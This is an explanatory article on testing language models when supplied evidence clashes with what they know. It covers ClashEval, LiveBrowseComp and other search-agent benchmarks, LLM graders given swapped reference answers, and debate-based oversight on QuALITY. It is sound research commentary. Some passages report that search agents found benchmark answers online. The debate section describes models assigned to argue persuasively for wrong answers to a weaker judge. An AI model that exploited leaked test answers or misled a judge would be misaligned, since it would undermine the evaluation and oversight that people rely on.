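As with the claims about Magic Johnson, it may seem odd to mark a model down for insisting that the US fought Germany. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this objection applies to some of their substitutions. In one, they replaced Saint Peter with the United Nations as the guardian of the gates of heaven, and a model has good reason to doubt a passage like that.

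But training on false passages can help a model use true ones. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to T5's training data, its memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from about 30% to under 3%. Its accuracy on unaltered questions whose answers hadn't appeared in training rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. Its accuracy on the unaltered training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, perhaps because it had been answering some of those from memory.

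The same results can lead to opposite conclusions about how well a model follows documents and how well it judges when to trust them. *ClashEval* (2024) compares models' answers from memory with their answers when given a document, which may contain an error. The table covers cases in which either the model's answer from memory or the document was right, but not both. The last two columns are simple averages calculated from the published figures. One counts an answer as correct if it follows the document, and the other if it is true.

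| Model | Followed a wrong document | Kept its own right answer | Followed a right document | Average for following the document | Average for being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 60.7% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 64.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 67.5% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 75.6% | 61.5% |
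| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 73.4% | 53.9% |

Claude Opus is the worst of these models at following documents and the best at giving true answers. GPT-4o is the best at following documents but second to last at giving true answers. These models are all old now, and the rankings are approximate because each model knew the answers to different questions. But they show that a tester has to decide which ability to measure before calling one model better than another.

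As in fact-checking, the instructions should tell the model about that decision. Tighidet and colleagues told their models to use only the document, so an answer from memory was a mistake even if it was true. Lee and colleagues similarly told graders to mark by a reference answer even if it was wrong. To test whether a model trusts documents appropriately, the prompt should instead ask for the true answer and warn that the document may contain errors. The T5 model received only a question and a passage, with no instruction about whether to believe the passage or its own memory, so its answer of "Germany" could fail one test and pass the other.

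Models can set aside facts they know when instructed to. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) told three small models to copy the answer from the supplied text if it was there. Given statements such as "Elkhorn Ridge is located in the continent of Dublin, according to records", the models almost never gave the true answer, which in this case is Antarctica. This is partly because the researchers selected questions that the models could answer correctly from memory and would answer wrongly with such a text. Still, the models had the right answers available and followed the text anyway. The prompt asked them to do so, so these results alone don't show that the models are gullible.

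An instruction to use only the document doesn't suit every test. It would make the question about the Eiffel Tower unanswerable, because the premise places Paris in Italy but doesn't state that the tower is in Paris. For questions like this, the model must be told to accept the premise and otherwise rely on what it already knows.

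## Search agents: removing the pages that hold the answer

A *search agent* is a language model that has to find its own evidence using a search tool. It writes a query, reads the titles and snippets that come back, opens pages that look useful, and uses what it has read to write the next query. It repeats this until it gives an answer.

A correct answer doesn't show that a search agent found the evidence for it. The agent may have known the answer from the start and run a few searches anyway, or it may have found the benchmark's own answer online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. For 60 of them, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer.

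The best-known test for search agents is OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find. In one, the agent must name a school from clues such as a three-day event the school held in 2002. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) reports three experiments on whether agents discover such answers by searching or mostly confirm answers they already had. It then introduces a new benchmark of the same name.

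### Answering with no tools

The researchers first had each model answer every question four times without search tools. They counted a question as solved if at least one of the four answers was right, a measure known as *pass@4*. On BrowseComp, scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

Pass@4 counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right, so a model with an independent 20% chance of being right on each attempt would score 59%. MiniMax may have been right all four times on the questions it solved, or only once, so its average accuracy on a single attempt could be from 11% to 44.5%. Still, these questions have no answer options, so a model is unlikely to get many right by luck.

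The researchers think models work out many of these answers from broad knowledge of the world. Some models may instead remember the benchmark. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that BrowseComp's answers have leaked into public data. We can't tell from a closed-book score which explanation applies, but either way the model didn't need to search.

Search still helped a lot. With tools, DeepSeek's score rose by 49.4 points to 69.8%, and MiniMax's rose by 28.5 points to 73.0%. So of the questions each model solved with tools, DeepSeek had failed at least 71% without them, and MiniMax at least 39%. DeepSeek's closed-book score may be too low, though, because the researchers turned off its reasoning for that test.

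### Searching when the answer isn't there

For the next experiment, the researchers used *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a version of the benchmark in which agents search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the web. It includes 830 of the benchmark's questions. For each question, people marked which documents support the clues (about six) and which of those contain the answer (about three). Most of the other documents came up in searches for parts of the questions but don't help to answer them.

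*LiveBrowseComp* removed every document marked as supporting the answer. The search tool still returned pages on related subjects.

| Model | No tools (pass@4) | Search with supporting pages removed (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
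| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with none. The researchers argue that a good agent would ignore unhelpful results and keep a plausible answer. They conclude that these agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and go wrong when they can't confirm them.

But an agent that drops an answer it can't support may be treating the evidence correctly. Suppose it gives its guess a 25% chance of being right. If the guess is right, it expects to find a supporting page 80% of the time, and if the guess is wrong, it expects to find none. When the search finds nothing, the probability that the guess is right falls to

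(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1) = 6%.

If an agent says it couldn't find the answer because researchers removed the pages that would have confirmed its guess, it has reasoned well. Most users would prefer this to a confident guess, but the agent gets no credit for it. The researchers do have a point that an agent with no better candidate should offer its guess, because this test doesn't penalize wrong answers.

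The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to "commit to your best answer" and make an educated guess when uncertain. The standard prompt for search agents told them to check their sources against each other and avoid unsupported speculation. (The Kimi models had their own search prompt.) Agents that ran out of steps were asked for a final answer, but were told to base it on the information they had gathered. Some of the 20-point drop may therefore come from agents following their instructions.

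### Did the agents give up or get lost?

The scores don't show whether the agents declined to answer or gave wrong answers. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They took *BrowseComp-Plus* questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and asked them again without search tools, either with no text or with passages that were probably on topic but didn't contain the answer. The table shows how often the models declined to answer.

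| Model | No text | Related text without the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.0% | 41.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0% | 31.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The two columns aren't perfectly matched, because all the prompts without text repeated the model's earlier wrong answer, while a quarter of those with text did not. But even if Gemma declined every question in that quarter, it must have declined at least 44% of the others. For Qwen, the figure is at least 22%.

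Unhelpful text therefore made Gemma and Qwen decline to answer much more often. This was an improvement here because their earlier answers were wrong. With the supporting pages removed, the same tendency would also make an agent drop correct answers. Nemotron hardly ever declined, so this explanation doesn't fit every model. None of these four models was tested in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment.

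Irrelevant text can also distract a model from an answer it knows. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), adding noisy search results lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 51.2 points on questions it had answered correctly from memory. Adding the correct passages still lowered it by 41.6 points. The models in *LiveBrowseComp* are far larger, but the pages left in the collection are unusually distracting because Chen and colleagues found them by searching for parts of the questions.

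Agents also seldom answer correctly from memory when an ordinary search fails. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on *BrowseComp-Plus* with all its pages in place. On the 366 questions where some agents found a page with the answer and others did not, those that found one were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. These figures don't show how the agents found the page, since an agent that already suspects the answer can search for it by name.

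A better test would replace the supporting pages instead of removing them, as Schuster and colleagues did with the evidence for claims. If the new pages consistently supported a different answer, an agent that follows its evidence would give that answer, while an agent that only seeks support for its guess would keep searching or repeat the guess. Refusals would also be easier to interpret, because the pages would still contain an answer.

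### Tracing the queries

The third experiment looked at where agents get their ideas for what to search. The researchers traced where each query's key information first appeared. They called a query *model-originated* if that was in the agent's own reasoning and *retrieval-originated* if it was in the search results. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose to over 60% late in the search.

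The researchers take this as further evidence that agents follow their own guesses instead of the pages they read. But the two categories don't separate a guess from an inference. An agent that reads about a festival in the capital of Bavaria and then searches for "Munich" is using the page, even if the word "Munich" first appears in its reasoning. Someone searching well would also try their own ideas, especially when earlier results were useless.

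They also measured how often agents used the supporting evidence they retrieved, counting it as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1.

GLM 5.1 had the lowest rate but was the most accurate of the six agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested on the same benchmark, answering 74.1% of questions correctly. A low rate may be partly harmless, because each question has about six supporting documents, some of which repeat information from others, and an agent may not mention a page that adds nothing new.

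Agents sometimes neglect the page they need. Pagadala and colleagues placed a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, and their two agents often didn't open it. When the researchers instead put the decisive passage in the prompt, Qwen3.5's accuracy was 51 points higher than with an unhelpful passage, and Nemotron's was 22 points higher. Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of steps and gave no answer.

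The share of errors that occur after retrieval varies by test. For five of the six agents in the study by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, most errors were on questions where the agent never retrieved a page with the answer. By contrast, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 failures reviewed involved a mistake after retrieval and 27.8% involved one before or during it, with some failures involving both.

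*Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests whether a document affected an agent's answer by deleting it from the results at one step, keeping everything before that step the same, and letting the agent continue. This is more direct than checking whether the agent mentions the document, which can't show whether the document affected the answer. A change in the answer can be attributed to the deletion, provided that the agent would have behaved the same way if rerun from that step with the document still there.

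Together, the three experiments show that BrowseComp scores reflect both what agents already know and what they can find. They don't establish the researchers' view that search serves mainly to confirm guesses, since tools let DeepSeek solve many questions that it couldn't answer in four attempts without them. Some of those answers may still have begun as guesses, because an agent with a search tool can check dozens of candidates. The best evidence for that view is that agents finished a distinct cluster of BrowseComp questions after very few searches, as we would expect if they already suspected the answers.

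### Questions about the last 90 days

The researchers wrote 335 new questions to stop agents from relying on memory. Each depends on at least one obscure fact from the 90 days before they built the benchmark. Agents can find these facts on the real web, unlike facts from an invented document, so they can search as they normally would.

The facts came from databases of news, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. The researchers removed widely reported events, which models might soon learn about through later training, and facts that could still change, such as a film's total earnings. Human writers then turned the remaining facts into puzzles with several steps. Reviewers discarded a question if they found older pages that could replace all the recent ones. To check that each answer was unique, they had four models each attempt the question eight times,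 and tested whether any other answer fitted all the clues.

A question with a recent clue can have an older answer. One question describes a vulnerability disclosed in 2026, uses its severity score to identify an older flaw in an email marketing tool, and asks for the older flaw's year. The answer is 2020, which a model might guess without knowing anything about 2026, so a closed-book test is still necessary. In this case every model scored below 2% on that test, which is reassuring.

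With search tools, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. The table compares six of them on the two benchmarks, using average accuracy over four attempts instead of pass@4.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
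| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* gives the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the published scores show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 29. If the loss of memory caused these drops, models that knew more answers beforehand should have lost more points. There is only weak evidence of this, and MiniMax lost slightly less than GLM 5.1 even though its closed-book score was almost twice as high.

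The researchers also say that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. BrowseComp's rank correlation was 0.87 with its Chinese counterpart and 0.74 with the new benchmark, which is lower but still fairly high. With only 335 questions, differences of two or three points between models could also be due to chance, which alone would change some rankings.

### Were the new questions simply harder?

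Agents would also score lower if the new questions were harder to research. To check this, the researchers had people who hadn't helped write the questions work on both benchmarks using only web search. Participants had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time on both.

Testing people is a sensible control because few of them know the obscure facts in either set. If the new questions took more searching, people should have solved fewer of them or needed longer. Their results were similar on both sets, so the 29-point drop is unlikely to be due to the new questions being harder for everyone.

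The questions could still be harder for agents in particular. All the agents used the same commercial search service, and if it covers recent, obscure pages poorly, an agent may fail where a person using another search engine succeeds. The researchers acknowledge that results may depend on the service. Running agents on a saved collection of pages for both benchmarks would help separate the effect of poor search coverage from that of the loss of memory.

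### What counts as knowing the answer already

Other benchmarks also use closed-book tests to remove questions that models can answer from memory, but their thresholds differ. *RECON* drops a question if at least two of its three models get it right. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) describes a stricter filter for training data, which drops a question if one model gets it right in any of five attempts.

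The rule matters a great deal for questions that models only sometimes get right. Suppose every attempt has an independent 20% chance of success.

| Rule | Chance that the question counts as known |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 20% |
| Right on at least two of three attempts | 10% |
| Right on at least one of four attempts (pass@4) | 59% |
| Right on at least one of five attempts | 67% |

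The strict rule leaves fewer questions that a model could answer from memory, but, like B-Clean, it also removes many multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly by luck.

*RECON*'s prompts also let the model decline, and a wrong answer to an ordinary multiple-choice question loses 0.2 points. A guess is worthwhile if its chance of being right is above one in six, but a cautious model may decline anyway. A closed-book filter that uses such a prompt will therefore keep some questions that the model could have answered. Models also differ in how readily they decline. In the study by Pagadala and colleagues, gpt-oss declined 29% of questions when it had no text, while Nemotron declined 1.5%. A closed-book score therefore depends on a model's willingness to guess as well as what it knows.

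The baseline also depends on the model. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), DeepSeek answered 36.65% of 3,869 questions exactly right without retrieval, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen to write the final answers in their search system so that its score would depend more on what the system found. They say this confirms that Qwen's correct answers depend on the evidence. But Qwen could answer nearly a fifth of the questions without any evidence, so its score still partly reflects what it already knew, though less than DeepSeek's would.

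A model can have a closed-book score above zero even on questions about events after its training data ends. For *EvoBrowseComp*, AI agents wrote 800 questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, scored 6.3% without tools in English and 10.3% in Chinese. It can't have remembered facts from 2026, so it must have guessed or inferred some answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 also powered the agents that wrote the questions, which may have made the answers easier for it to guess, as seems to have happened with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o's invented news.

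### Why these tests expire

A test built on recent facts, like a published set of invented documents, stops working once new models have trained on its contents. This may already be happening to *LiveBrowseComp*. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the training cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1 as June 2026, a month after *LiveBrowseComp* came out. A low closed-book score therefore applies only to the models tested, just as a filter that works for one model can fail for a stronger one.

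Replacing the questions is expensive. *LiveBrowseComp* needs human writers and several rounds of checking. *EvoBrowseComp* automated the work, but this took about 40,000 hours of GPU time, and updates are planned only once a year. Each update will test the best available models without tools, remove questions that most of them answer correctly, and generate new ones from more recent facts. Between updates, a new model could gain an advantage from what it learned in training.

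Kim and colleagues restrict the models instead of the questions. Their benchmark tests whether a system can find earlier papers that would have helped a research project, using projects published in 2025 and 2026. For the main comparison, they use only agents built on models whose training data ended before any of those projects were published, such as GPT-4.1 and o3. They also block web search so that the agents can't find the projects' finished papers. They include Claude Fable 5.1 only as a reference point, because it may have seen most of those finished papers in training. This makes the comparison cleaner but excludes the newest models until the researchers add newer papers.

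## Automated graders: swapping the reference answer

Models phrase the same answer in many ways, so a program that looks for exact matches will mark some right answers wrong. Many researchers therefore use a language model as the grader. Its prompt contains the question, a reference answer, the answer to be graded and rules for comparing the two answers. One widely used prompt, from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, includes an example question about the names of Barack Obama's children. With the reference "Malia and Sasha", the grader should accept the names in either order and forgive a misspelling, but mark "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect.

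The reference answer matters most when the grader doesn't know the answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggle to grade questions they can't answer. Given better references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed more with human annotators than GPT-4o did when given machine-written references.

A grader can often answer the question without the reference. In their January 2026 study, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 1,000 science questions from the SciQ dataset, and its answers matched the reference on 904. If it had graded without reading the references, relying on its own answers for those 904 questions and guessing on the other 96, about 95% of its verdicts would have been right. Its actual grading accuracy was 98.5%, so memory could account for nearly all of it.

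### Four combinations with known verdicts

To find out whether a grader uses the reference, Lee and colleagues replaced it with a wrong one. One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, and the swapped one is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. They also wrote a sentence giving each answer, which makes four combinations:

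| | Answer names Buffon | Answer names Joyce John II |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Buffon | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference: Joyce John II | Incorrect | Correct |

This is the same layout as the symmetric test set for fact-checking, so a grader can't get all four right without using the reference. The main measure is

Accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

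A grader that always uses the true answer instead of the reference scores 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones, a gap of 100 points. A small gap is good only if accuracy is high, because a grader that rejects everything scores 50% both times and has no gap.

Lee and colleagues tested 13 graders on about 3,450 questions from four datasets. A *random swap* replaces the reference answer with the answer to another question in the same dataset, matched by type, such as a person for a person. A *plausible swap* replaces it with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as Jens Lehmann for the goalkeeper question.

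### Rejecting answers that match the reference

The table shows nine of the graders on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns break down the accuracy with swapped references.

| Grader | Original references | Swapped references | Rejected the true answer, as it should | Accepted the matching answer, as it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 32.1% |
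| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 91.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o mostly behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. It scored 49.8% with swapped references, and would have scored close to zero if it had ignored them. It accepted about 96% of the true answers when the reference agreed with them and rejected 85.5% when the reference didn't. But it accepted only 14.0% of the false answers that matched a swapped reference.

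The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B made the opposite mistake. It accepted nearly all the answers that matched the swapped reference, but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted it, as if an answer only had to match the reference or be true. Its overall accuracy is only 8.5 points higher than GPT-4o's, so the accuracy gap alone doesn't show how differently the two models grade.

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B did worse than a grader that rejects everything. When the reference is swapped, grading by the reference always gives the opposite verdict from grading by the truth, so about 65% of these two graders' verdicts matched the truth rather than the reference.

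### Does a more capable grader follow the reference?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem, which they call a "fundamental limitation" of these graders. Their evidence comes mostly from comparing models of different sizes. On questions that people had typed into Google, the gap under random swaps was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 30.4 for Qwen-2.5-32B. It was also larger for Qwen-3-30B than for Qwen-3-4B.

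These comparisons show that a larger model isn't necessarily a better grader, but size is only one part of capability. GPT-5, the strongest grader in the study, had a gap of 2.3 points on SciQ and no more than 2.8 on any dataset with either kind of swap. Its error rate on SciQ still roughly doubled, from 2.4% to 4.7%, but such small gaps make it hard to call the problem a fundamental limitation.

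Training a model to reason before it answers may be part of the explanation. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. But among the 4B models, the reasoning version's gap was only about four points smaller, so reasoning seems to help much more in the larger model.

### Swapping in the grader's own belief

To find out why graders fail, Lee and colleagues asked each grader the questions without a reference. Where its answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. For GPT-4o, this produced swapped references for 327 of the 1,000 Google questions. With these references, the gap nearly disappeared for all the graders.

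The researchers conclude that graders can follow a swapped reference when it agrees with what they believe, and fail when it doesn't. The control does rule out some more mundane explanations, such as a general fault in how the swapped answers were written. But if graders simply went with their own beliefs, the gap should have reversed, with lower accuracy on the originals than on the swaps, because in these cases the original reference contradicts the grader's belief.

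Perhaps the graders held these beliefs only weakly. For example, one question asks for a word that means separation of church and state. The reference is "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism", but it would probably accept either as the reference. The grader's own answer is also much more plausible than a random name, so the control doesn't show whether graders failed under random swaps because the reference contradicted their knowledge or because it was absurd.

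Two other results better support the idea that knowledge is the cause. When Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with very famous or very obscure ones, the famous names produced larger gaps for every grader. A model's training data covers Dwayne Johnson well enough to rule out that he played the Elephant Man, but it may include nothing about an obscure person. The gaps were also smaller for questions about facts that change quickly, for which what a model learned in training is less reliable.

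### Telling the grader to follow the reference

The SimpleQA prompt tells the grader to compare the answer with a "gold target", but not what to do if the target looks wrong. Some other prompts are stricter. The *VerifyBench* (2025) prompt tells the grader not to check the answer's correctness for itself, and the *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) prompt tells it not to use outside knowledge.

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. The table gives the accuracy gaps, in points, for SciQ and for PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions.

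| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Shown examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoned several times, majority verdict | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

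The direct instruction warned GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to follow the reference anyway. This reduced every gap, but a 34-point gap remained on SciQ under random swaps. Since GPT-4o had been told what to do, its remaining errors are failures to follow instructions. Examples hardly helped, even though they included the goalkeeper question with Joyce John II as the reference.

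Reasoning nearly closed the gap for plausible swaps on PopQA but widened it for random swaps on SciQ. A gap of 66.2 points means accuracy with the swapped references was at most 33.8%. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a right verdict under random swaps to a wrong one. GPT-4o had overruled the reference in all of them. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the swapped reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate answer repeated the mistake and that the right answer was Shere Khan.

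Lee and colleagues suggest training graders on cases where the reference contradicts what they know, but they haven't tested this.

### When the reference is absurd

If an answer key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, a teacher would probably assume the key was wrong. Another random swap changes the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. It isn't obvious that a grader should treat such answers as correct.

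The results with plausible swaps suggest that much of the problem comes from the absurdity of the random ones. One plausible swap has Iceland made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes, which a grader could hardly mistake for a misprint. Lee and colleagues kept a plausible swap only if none of the 13 graders judged it to be the right answer, so these references also contradicted the graders' own judgments. Even so, Llama-3.3-70B's gap on SciQ fell from 59.8 points with random swaps to 13.2 with plausible ones, and its gap with plausible swaps was 3.5 points or less on the other three datasets. GPT-4o's gaps also fell by more than half, but it still accepted only 60.5% of the matching answers on SciQ.

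Lee and colleagues reply that a grader should apply the reference even when it would answer differently itself. As with false documents, that is fair if the prompt gives this instruction. The standard prompt doesn't, and it allows only the verdicts correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a grader may be able to flag a problem with the reference only by rejecting the answer. Adding a verdict for "the reference looks wrong" would show which graders had detected the problem.

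Such a verdict would also be useful in ordinary grading, because real references have faults. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that reference-based grading of 624 answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A grader therefore has good reason to trust a match with the reference and to be more careful about a mismatch. GPT-4o's most common error under swaps was to reject answers that matched the reference, which would rarely be justified with ordinary references.

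### Newer graders and rubrics

Two later studies tested newer graders by removing the reference answer instead of replacing it. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Removing the detailed marking criteria but keeping the official answers made little difference. When Lin also removed the official answers, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks and the graders agreed less. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, fell from 0.888 to 0.628.

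The graders could still tell good answers from bad ones on a maths question they could solve themselves. They did much worse on questions that could only be checked against the reference answer. So they used the reference answer when they needed it, but this doesn't show what they would do if the one for the maths question were wrong.

A grader can also rely too much on the reference. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, used LLMs to grade 570 students' computer vision exams. With the reference solutions, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite marked an average of 1.8 points too low out of 35, and without them it marked 3.3 points too high. But an open Qwen model became more accurate without them, perhaps because it had been penalising good solutions that differed from the reference. On a second exam, removing the reference solutions made almost no difference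 to that model.

For open-ended answers, the closest equivalent of swapping the reference answer is reversing the *rubric*, the list of criteria an answer should meet. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria for medical advice and kept the advice the same. Their grader, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another.

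However, an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. If "recommends an urgent appointment" becomes "advises against an urgent appointment", an answer that never mentions appointments meets neither. In most of the pairs, the grader marked the answer as failing both times. The grader also did poorly when Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and reversed the answer. Its verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%, while coin flips would give 25% for each. With a grader this weak, or test items this noisy, the results can't show much about whether prior beliefs cause its errors.

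Graders can respond strongly to a rubric in other circumstances. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model revised a handwritten rubric and added requirements, such as advice on how to fix a problem, and the share of correct work that passed fell from 97% to 6%. But an extra requirement only gives the grader another reason to fail an answer. Under a reversed medical criterion, the grader may have to reward advice it would otherwise judge bad, much as a swapped reference requires it to accept an answer it would otherwise judge false.

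## Debate: judges who cannot see the source text

When people ask a model a question they can't answer themselves, they have no reference answer to check its response against and must decide whether to believe it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a solution. Two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. The method assumes that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the debater with the right answer should usually win.

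Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one model. They have this consultant argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%.

Testing these methods requires questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. In the most common setup, the debaters read a story that the judge can't see. The judge's evidence is the transcript, which contains the debaters' arguments and any lines they quote from the story. Unlike the evidence in earlier sections, this evidence comes from debaters who are trying to win.

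### Questions that skimming won't answer

Most of these studies use the *QuALITY* dataset. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, mostly with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read stories and articles of up to 6,000 words and write four-option questions about them.

Other people then checked each question in two ways. In the timed check, five people read the question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords and five more seconds to answer. In the untimed check, people read the whole text first. A question counts as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong but the untimed readers got it right. About half of the questions (3,360 of 6,737) are hard. On a sample of the hard questions, the majority answer of three new readers with unlimited time was right 89.1% of the time.

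Pang and colleagues designed the timed check to remove questions that a quick search can answer. It also removes some, but not all, of the questions that people can guess from the options. If a question's options gave each timed reader a 50% chance of guessing right, the question would still pass half the time.

Like the filters for exams and images, this check favours questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Most debate studies strengthen the effect by keeping only two options, the right answer and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. A judge who picks the answer that sounds more plausible may therefore score below 50%.

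### What to compare a judge's score with

Besides consultancy, two other scores help to interpret a judge's accuracy, that of a judge who sees only the question and the options (the closed-book baseline) and that of a judge who has the full text. Dividing the gain from debate over the baseline by the gain from the full text gives the share of the gap that debate closed. Xia uses the same measure for long documents.

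If judges are more accurate after reading a debate than when answering alone, the transcript helped, and if they are more accurate with debate than with consultancy, hearing from the other side helped. Neither comparison shows whether the judges relied on the quotations or on how well the debaters argued.

### The first studies found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid professional writers to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question about a passage, and to pick up to three supporting extracts from it. 194 online workers then judged which answer was right, with 90 seconds to look at the passage. Sometimes they saw only the passage, sometimes the extracts too, and sometimes the arguments as well.

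Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the passage alone, 72% to 74% with the extracts added, and 68% to 72% with both extracts and arguments, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

Superficial features also influenced the workers. Each extra extract made them about 4 points more likely to choose an answer, and every ten extra words of argument made them about 1 point more likely, although arguments for right answers were not longer than those for wrong ones.

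The writers in that study never saw each other's arguments, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, they were right 74.8% of the time with the passage and extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

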